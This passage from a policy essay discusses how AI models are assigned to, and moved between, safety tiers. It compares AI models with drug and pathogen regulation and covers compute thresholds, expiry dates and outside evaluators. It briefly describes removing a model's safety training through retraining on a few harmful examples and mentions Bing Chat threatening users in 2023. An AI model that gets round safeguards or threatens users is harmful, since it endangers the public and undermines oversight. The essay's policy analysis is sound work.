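Nobody has reliable figures for AI. The benefits that a strict tier might delay are also hard to compare with the harm, since, as Caputo and colleagues point out, one may be economic growth and the other deaths in a terrorist attack. But the formula still shows what a position implies. A person who would restrict a model only when 90% sure that it is dangerous is treating needless restriction as nine times as bad as the harm.

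*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that, under the European law principle of proportionality, a measure is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. Regulators therefore need not show that the two balance exactly, and they have some discretion when the assessment is complex. They could probably defend a cautious starting tier whose burden is close to its benefit, but not one whose burden is far greater.

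### How models differ from pathogens and drugs

| | Pathogens | Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a wrong placement matters | Often decades | Often decades | Months for one model, perhaps years for a rule about a class |
| Whether the hazard changes | Yes, through mutation or deliberate changes | Not for a given chemical | Yes, with better tools, prompts and more computing |
| Who can study it in a strict tier | Laboratories with the right facilities and permits | Researchers with a special registration | The developer, and outsiders it admits |
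| Whether officials can undo a lenient placement | Not if the microbe has escaped and spread | Usually, though slowly | Yes for a model on the developer's servers, no for published weights |

A mistake about one AI model may matter for only a few months, because a newer model soon replaces it. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.5 that November and Opus 4.6 the following February. With the invented numbers, placing a model in the cautious tier for six months is worthwhile if the chance that it needs that tier is more than about 1%.

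However, Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections to every model that can help people with basic training make known weapons, so each successor is placed in the same tier. Because this rule covers a class of models, its costs can build up for years, as they did for cannabis. The comparison isn't exact, because a drug stays the same while AI models keep getting more capable. A rule that was too strict for the models of 2025 may suit those of 2027. A rule can also become unnecessary if society's defences improve, for example if companies that sell synthetic DNA get better at screening orders.

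The hazard is also harder to measure. A drug's pharmacology doesn't depend on its user's tools, but an AI model's test score depends on how the tester runs it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave models far more tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved the average score on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Scores on two software engineering tests and one medical test rose by less than 1.5 points each.

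These averages are rough, because the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. The institute's hacking challenges are a clearer warning. All ten models tested on them were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the testers did not find out how good the models were. Newer models also tended to gain more from large limits, so a test with a fixed limit may understate ability more with each generation.

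Feedback also increased the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they weren't. A hacker can often see at once whether an attempt has worked, but someone growing a pathogen may wait days to find out. Tests with instant feedback may therefore be a better guide to the danger from hackers than from bioweapons.

A low score on a cheap test is thus weak evidence for a lenient placement. The placement can also become outdated if somebody invents a better way to use the same model. Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping older models trained with similar data and computing power, and testing one from each group whenever a new technique appears. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether models in a group respond alike to new techniques.

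A developer can study its own restricted model more easily than scientists could study Schedule I drugs. Its staff can test the model with the safeguards off without asking anyone's permission. Outside researchers need the developer's permission to do this, and they may learn little from using the public version. Some research on how models work internally also requires access to the weights. Companies also choose what to disclose. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Microsoft fixed the problems that led Bing Chat to threaten users in 2023 but never published a report on what had caused them.

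A strict AI tier probably delays evidence less than Schedule I did, but much of the evidence comes from a company with a stake in the results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes giving outside researchers access and collecting reports of harm. Researchers could start work while a model is still restricted, but most reports of harm come in after people start using it.

Publishing a model's weights is a downgrade that nobody can reverse. Websites that host models can remove them, which stops many casual users, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that determined people can still get copies that others have saved. A developer that keeps the weights private can publish them later. In 1976, Robert Sinsheimer made much the same argument for starting recombinant DNA work under high containment.

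### The case for starting high

The case for a conservative default is strongest for these open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability if its developer plans to publish the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor users, close accounts and block requests. Publication removes those protections and gives the model to every kind of user at once. An amateur doesn't need the skill to remove the model's safety training, because an expert can do it and share the result.

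Tse and colleagues would therefore judge an open-weight model by what a skilled, well-funded group could make it do after retraining it. A few harmful examples can be enough to undo safety training, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them. In the formula, p should describe the model without its safeguards, and C_u should include all the harm the developer could have stopped by withdrawing a private model.

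One objection to a cautious starting tier is that withholding weights also has serious drawbacks. Scientists use open models to check developers' claims, security teams run them on their own computers to find flaws, and people in poorer countries adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues accept all of this, and suggest that open models might strengthen society's defences enough to justify a higher threshold later. Withholding a model also prevents little harm if criminals can already use an equally capable open one.

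This reply is persuasive for models well behind the leading ones, but weaker for a model with a new dangerous ability, because the developer can delay publication without giving up most of the benefits. The Chinese company Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and to customers through an API. It published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, so the model started under a cautious default that could be lifted after evaluation. The praise for this release comes from a framework that Z.AI helped write, so the example shows that a company can release a model this way, but not that the evaluations were good enough.

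Removing dangerous material from the training data can also make publication safer. Bengio and colleagues report that this can make a model resist harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. It resembles using a weakened strain of a pathogen, since the hazard is smaller. But a user can still give the model the missing information, so the weakening is less dependable than the loss of a virulence gene.

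Casper and colleagues argue more broadly for acting early, because waiting for evidence can prevent people from gathering it. Companies disclose selectively, and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

Their argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with a system, such as a ban on releasing it. *Process* rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Process rules usually cost less and produce evidence, so they lower C_o and shorten the time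 a wrong placement lasts.

One objection is that the paperwork could become heavy or lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome parts, and that any stricter rules would come from people acting on what they had learned. The first point doesn't help smaller companies that made no such promise. Process requirements can also be expensive. Under the select agent rules, laboratories had to pay for guards and cameras as well as paperwork. A strict AI tier that requires only documents would cost much less than one that also requires similar security.

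### The case for showing added risk first

Others would restrict a model only after somebody has shown that it adds to the danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess this *marginal risk*, the extra danger from an open model compared with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

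- specify the threat
- assess the danger that exists without open models
- assess the existing defences
- present evidence of the added risk
- consider how hard it would be to defend against
- state the uncertainties and assumptions.

If a model explains how to culture a bacterium, but the same instructions are in a textbook and the hard part is laboratory skill, restricting the model may burden biologists without stopping an attacker. A capability test alone wouldn't reveal this, because it measures what information the model can provide, not how much difference that information makes. People who use the framework also have to state what they disagree about. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier misuse studies had examined different steps under different assumptions.

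"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) found that existing research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models. That finding alone doesn't support starting models either unrestricted or in the strict tier. The gap in research leaves models unrestricted if regulators must prove added risk, but keeps them in the strict tier if developers must prove that there is none.

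The most serious objection is that small increases in risk add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. If each of twenty releases made the total risk 5% higher than before, the final risk would be about 2.7 times the original. The report proposes setting a fixed level of tolerable risk before comparing models. This answers the objection while keeping marginal analysis, although someone still has to choose the level and measure the total risk.

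Supporters of evidence-first policy also worry about invented probabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. This is a fair criticism of using the formula for unprecedented catastrophes, since anyone can justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough C_u. The criticism is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, because researchers can run trials. Even without an estimate of p, someone still has to choose the model's starting tier.

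Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that they didn't disclose in it. Readers should know about these ties, but they don't show that the argument is wrong. The article also made a fairly modest demand, for a "high evidentiary standard" for the risks behind "highly committal policy". That still allows low-burden rules that gather information.

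The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both could accept mandatory testing under uncertainty and want good evidence before a permanent ban. They disagree most about burdensome restrictions that might be temporary. The formula favours starting in a high tier if the placement is short and researchers can study the model in the meantime. If the restriction is likely to last for decades, it favours waiting for evidence unless the possible harm is much greater still. Bengio and colleagues note that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

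### Compute as a cheap first sort

Testing every model thoroughly would be expensive, so regulators need a quick way to choose which ones to examine. They usually use training compute, which identifies a whole class of models before anyone has tested them, just as chemical structure did for fentanyl-related substances.

The Frontier Model Forum considers compute easy to measure but a worse guide to danger than tests of ability. Compute may still be good enough if crossing the threshold only triggers registration and testing. If these cost 0.05 in the invented units, examining a model would be worthwhile when there was more than a 0.1% chance that it needed stricter safeguards, assuming the tests would find the problem. Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds on similar grounds, since a mistake mainly leads to unnecessary paperwork. That defence is weaker for the EU's threshold, which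 triggers more than testing and paperwork.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that setting a threshold below the level of the leading models is the most cautious option but may burden developers unnecessarily. Any threshold also soon becomes outdated as models change from year to year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

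| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast extends trends from 2017 to 2023 and counts models that developers may never offer in Europe, so it doesn't directly predict how many the EU will regulate. But it's reasonably clear that the number will rise. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

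A fixed threshold can also miss dangerous models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the American and European thresholds ignore the computing that a model uses after training. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training might take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or make many attempts, which would put the model well below the EU's threshold instead of well above it. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra computing at the time of use did raise scores, which supports the general point, but their results don't establish that it can replace 99% of the training. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as an initial screen and add controls on how people use the models.

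*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. It instead defines frontier AI by performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Kumar and Manning examine a relative compute threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, this would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

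Relative thresholds keep a regulator's workload manageable, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is. A model that could help a novice make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even if newer models have pushed it out of the regulated group. A regulator could use a relative threshold to decide which new models to test first, but would need a fixed standard of ability to decide which ones require strict safeguards.

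## How a model should move between tiers, and who should decide

A cautious starting tier is most useful when a model stays in it only briefly, so whoever writes the tier should also plan how models will leave it. Congress put cannabis in Schedule I without a review date, and it stayed there for over fifty years. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws a similar lesson from the early internet, where the first design choices had lasting effects.

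### Dates and deadlines

A provisional placement with an expiry date lapses unless somebody makes the full case for keeping it. This worked for benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, the two fentanyl relatives that turned out to be essentially inactive. Their emergency listing lapsed in 1986 without anyone having to petition. The expiry date worked less well for the fentanyl class as a whole, because Congress kept extending it.

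An expiry date also relies on the people who want the control to justify it. DEA staff usually do, but at an AI company, the staff who would have to justify the placement are employed by the firm that gains if it lapses.

No major developer's framework puts an expiry date on a provisional tier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the closest equivalent, a rule Anthropic adopted in November 2026. After training a model, the company waits 14 days before letting it do research on improving later models. Two weeks is probably enough to run existing tests, but far too short for a laboratory trial.

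Review at fixed intervals makes someone reconsider a placement without deciding the outcome in advance, but without criteria for changing the placement, reviews can keep confirming it indefinitely. HHS must review the select agent list every two years, and *Brucella* eventually came off it. No agent moved out of Tier 1, though, probably because nobody had published what would justify such a move.

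Anthropic comes closest to this among AI developers. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly released models and discusses whether it has crossed its thresholds. These reports should reveal when a model has become more dangerous, but the policy has no provision for checking whether a model under ASL-3 protections still needs them. OpenAI and Google review their frameworks every year, but those reviews cover the rules rather than each model's tier.

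A deadline for answering petitions would help outsiders who think a placement is wrong. After Gettman filed his cannabis petition, the DEA took more than two years to ask for a scientific evaluation. Congress has since given the DEA a 60-day deadline, but only for acting on applications to research cannabis. But a hurried agency can simply refuse a petition, or reuse the reasons from an old refusal, as the DEA did with its reasons from 2016.

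Somebody also has to decide what happens if the deadline passes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, because CAISI couldn't block a release and the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI ran out of time. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on the agency's staffing. If the deadline for answering a petition to lower a model's tier passes, the model should stay in its current tier and a named senior official should make the decision. Developers don't take such petitions. The EU lets providers ask for reassessment but sets no deadline for the answer.

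### Evidence, exceptions and triggers

A deadline doesn't help a petitioner much if they can't gather the evidence. In 1988 the DEA wanted evidence that drugs were in wide medical use, even though doctors couldn't prescribe them. The rules for excluding select agent strains are better because a scientist in a registered laboratory can weaken a bacterium, test it in mice and use the results to apply for an exclusion while the bacterium is still in the strict tier.

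For an AI model, the equivalent would be a supervised trial in which novices use it without its safeguards while the public version stays restricted. A year without misuse would be much weaker evidence, since the safeguards may have prevented it. The test can also be too easy to pass, which is the main worry about the "some credible scientific support" that HHS accepted for cannabis. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google haven't said what result would be enough to move a model to a lower tier.

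Sometimes only part of a placement is too strict, and regulators can split it. The EU let laboratories run diagnostic tests for SARS-CoV-2 under lighter containment than it required for growing the virus, and the 2026 cannabis order divided one plant between two schedules. AI developers already use this kind of split more than any of the other methods. Since October 2024, Anthropic has required the ASL-3 safeguards on a generally available model to withstand intensive attempts to break them, while for internal use and trusted customers it relies on access controls and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safeguards by stage, with isolation during research, close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

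Exceptions can grow too broad. The lenient rule for hydrocodone combinations came to cover every hydrocodone product on the American market. An exemption for trusted customers could expand in the same way if a company keeps adding to the list, so the company should at least publish how many customers are exempt.

After a model moves down a tier, somebody has to watch for signs that the move was a mistake. On the day of the move, the developer could write down which measurement would reverse it and who will take that measurement. The historical support for this comes mainly from cases where nobody did it. When British officials stopped recommending respirators for routine COVID-19 care, they hadn't said what evidence would make them recommend respirators again, and the dispute lasted two years. British ministers returned cannabis to Class B because they chose to, not because it had crossed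 a threshold set in 2004.

A rise in attempted misuse, or a higher score when testers rerun the old tests with new tools, would be a better trigger for restoring safeguards than a catastrophe, which the tier is meant to prevent. To detect attempted misuse, the developer would have to keep monitoring users after it removed the filters. Anthropic must report changes to its safeguards and what they imply for overall risk, so outsiders can follow them, but no particular finding automatically restores a safeguard. No trigger can recover weights that the developer has already published.

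### A worked case

Suppose a developer finishes model A and can't rule out that it helps novices make a weapon. It puts A in the higher tier on 10 January, and its staff think there is a 10% chance that A belongs there. Trial results in June show that slightly more novices succeeded with A than without it, but the difference could easily be chance. The staff lower their estimate to 8%. In early July the developer finishes model B, which is stronger.

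| Rule | Model A in July | Model B in July |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry | Stays in the higher tier, and nobody has to decide anything | Joins A, because it is stronger |
| Automatic expiry after six months | Drops to the lower tier, though the trial settled nothing | Goes into the higher tier on its own tests, or follows A down |
| Review after six months, with written reasons either way | Probably stays for another six months while the developer gets better evidence | Gets its own decision, with its own reasons |

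If there were no expiry date, the developer could have five models in the higher tier a few years later, each placed there because the previous one was, and still have only one inconclusive trial.

If model A's restrictions expire automatically while the stronger model B stays restricted, anyone who wants dangerous help can use A. If the developer instead argues that B is only a little stronger than A, B moves down too, even though A's tier changed only because a date passed. Automatic expiry would also give a developer that wants the lower tier a reason to run a small or slow trial.

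Reviewers can consider how long the next placement will last. On the invented costs used earlier (1 a year for over-classification, 50 for under-classification), keeping A in the higher tier for six more months is worthwhile if the chance that it belongs there is above 1%, but keeping it there for five more years would require a chance above 9%. An 8% chance would therefore justify a six-month renewal but not an open-ended placement.

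The written reasons would cover why the trial was inconclusive and how large a better one must be. They could also list the vetted laboratories that may use A without filters in the meantime. Most customers will have moved to B by the next January, so the new trial should probably test B.

This rule can fail too, if each renewal repeats the last one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* already argues for requiring structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so asking for written reasons wouldn't add much work. Making sure the reasons have substance is harder. One remedy is to require new evidence at each renewal, or an explanation of why there is none, and to hand the decision to somebody outside the company after a second renewal on the same evidence.

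### Four kinds of decision-maker

Congress split drug scheduling between scientists and police mainly because it worried about controlling drugs too strictly. *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* quotes a congressman who told the House in 1970 that the health secretary could veto moving a drug to a higher schedule. It also cites a 1980 article saying that the DEA's policy was that it might choose a lower schedule than the health department recommended, but not a higher one. The essay itself argues that the department can block moves in either direction but often adopts the DEA's findings.

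That split made it harder to move a drug to a stricter schedule, which is how hydrocodone combinations stayed in Schedule III for so long. A version for AI should instead make it harder to move a model to a lower tier. An outside evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous would bind the company, but the company could always be stricter than the evaluator advised.

A standing expert committee, like NIH's for recombinant DNA, has the best record of lowering requirements in an orderly way. But such a committee works well only if its members are well chosen. The molecular biologists who wrote the first DNA rules hadn't consulted enough specialists in infection, and the British committee on masks held to its view of airborne spread for two years.

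Independent AI experts are also scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out California's AI law, reports that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field, but a standing committee would need rules about conflicts of interest and about how soon a member may join a company.

Ministers who are free to overrule advice can act quickly, and voters can remove them. British minister Jacqui Smith moved cannabis back to a stricter class against her advisory council's recommendation, about eighteen months after the government asked the council for advice. The same freedom would let a government punish a company it disliked or favour another. Third Way, a think tank that wants mandatory vetting of AI models, warns that politicised decisions might even let more dangerous models onto the market.

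The developer knows the model best and can act before anyone else has seen it. Anthropic restricted Opus 4 and OpenAI restricted Astra when no outsider could have ordered them to. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the assessment's argument depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and staff can report violations anonymously. These are real checks, but nobody outside the company can overrule its decision.

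### Does the ratchet turn the other way?

The DEA lost little when cannabis stayed in Schedule I, because the burden fell mostly on researchers and patients. A developer that assigns its own models' tiers bears much of the burden of a strict one. Constantin (2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Drug companies can also profit from lenient schedules, but they don't set them. One would therefore expect AI models to slip into lower tiers, whereas drugs tended to get stuck in Schedule I.

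So far the placements don't show this pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI moved models up on uncertain evidence and don't appear to have moved any back down. The pressure is easier to see in the rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the policy's second version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

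This makes commercial sense, because lowering the tier of a well-known model would attract attention and help only that model, while a new definition helps every later one. So the commercial interest probably does reverse the ratchet, but mostly through rewritten thresholds.

Competition for recruits can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. Those companies then tend to take an interest in the same practices. He also accepts that competition can drive standards down, and that self-regulation isn't a complete solution because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

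### Outside evaluators and government powers

Outside review of the developers' judgements began in earnest in 2026, and its terms matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For the review of automated research that METR published two weeks later, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that any redaction had been made. In November OpenAI began a pilot with METR and three other groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These arrangements give outsiders evidence, but the company still chooses the tier.

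The White House has mostly let AI companies keep overseeing themselves. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

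Several proposals would go further:

- A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers disclose a model's data, weights and architecture to a federal evaluation programme before deployment, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.
- In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or delay dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reports that this would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.
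- A bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have licensed private verifiers report to CAISI at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to an opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.
- In November Amodei extended the proposed blocking power to training and internal use. Stanton reports that he wants a well-defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

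The Obernolte-Trahan bill comes closest to the drug law's split because one body makes the technical finding and another enforces it. Its supporters prefer private verifiers because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that with only about five leading developers, government assessors might be faster. Both points are reasonable, and private groups could invent the tests while an agency makes the finding. The agency's role would matter most for moves to a lower tier, since a verifier that depends on developers for business has a reason to approve them.

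None of this is likely to become federal law soon. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

### Moving a model or rewriting the threshold

Moving a model to another tier affects only that model, whereas rewriting a threshold also affects models that nobody has built yet. The two are easy to confuse because either can take a model out of a strict tier. The DEA wrote a new test of medical use while it was deciding about MDMA, and HHS did the same with cannabis. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, when Astra had just come close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical two weeks later, so the rewrite doesn't seem to have kept the model out of that tier.

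Anthropic has fairly detailed rules for rewriting its policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. About once a year an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but doesn't judge the substance. Williams and Freund also found that the February 2026 version removed radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why.

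NIH gave at least 30 days' notice of changes to its recombinant DNA rules and let anyone comment. Anthropic already asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days, so a similar period should be practical for AI. The requirements for moving a model up or down a tier could depend on which mistake is harder to undo.

| Change | Notice | Reasons | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
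| Moving a model up | None | Brief at first, with the evidence to follow | Afterwards |
| Moving a model down | About 30 days | Evidence about that model, and what would reverse the move | Before it takes effect |
| Tightening a threshold | None | The gap it closes | Afterwards |
| Loosening a threshold | At least 30 days from a public draft | How each current model would fare under the old and new wording | Before it takes effect, with public comment |

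A developer should also use the old definition to finish any assessment already under way. Otherwise it can avoid an unwelcome result by changing the definition before the result arrives.

Stable wording also lets outsiders check the developer's conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) could compare METR's public assessment with Anthropic's published definition of dramatic acceleration without working on the assessment or seeing the unredacted version. If the company had recently reworded the definition, the comparison would have been much less useful.

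Giving notice keeps a bad rule in force for longer. Thirty days is far less than the two and a half years for which NIH's first DNA rules were frozen, but Anthropic has released successive top models three months apart, and thirty days is a third of that gap.
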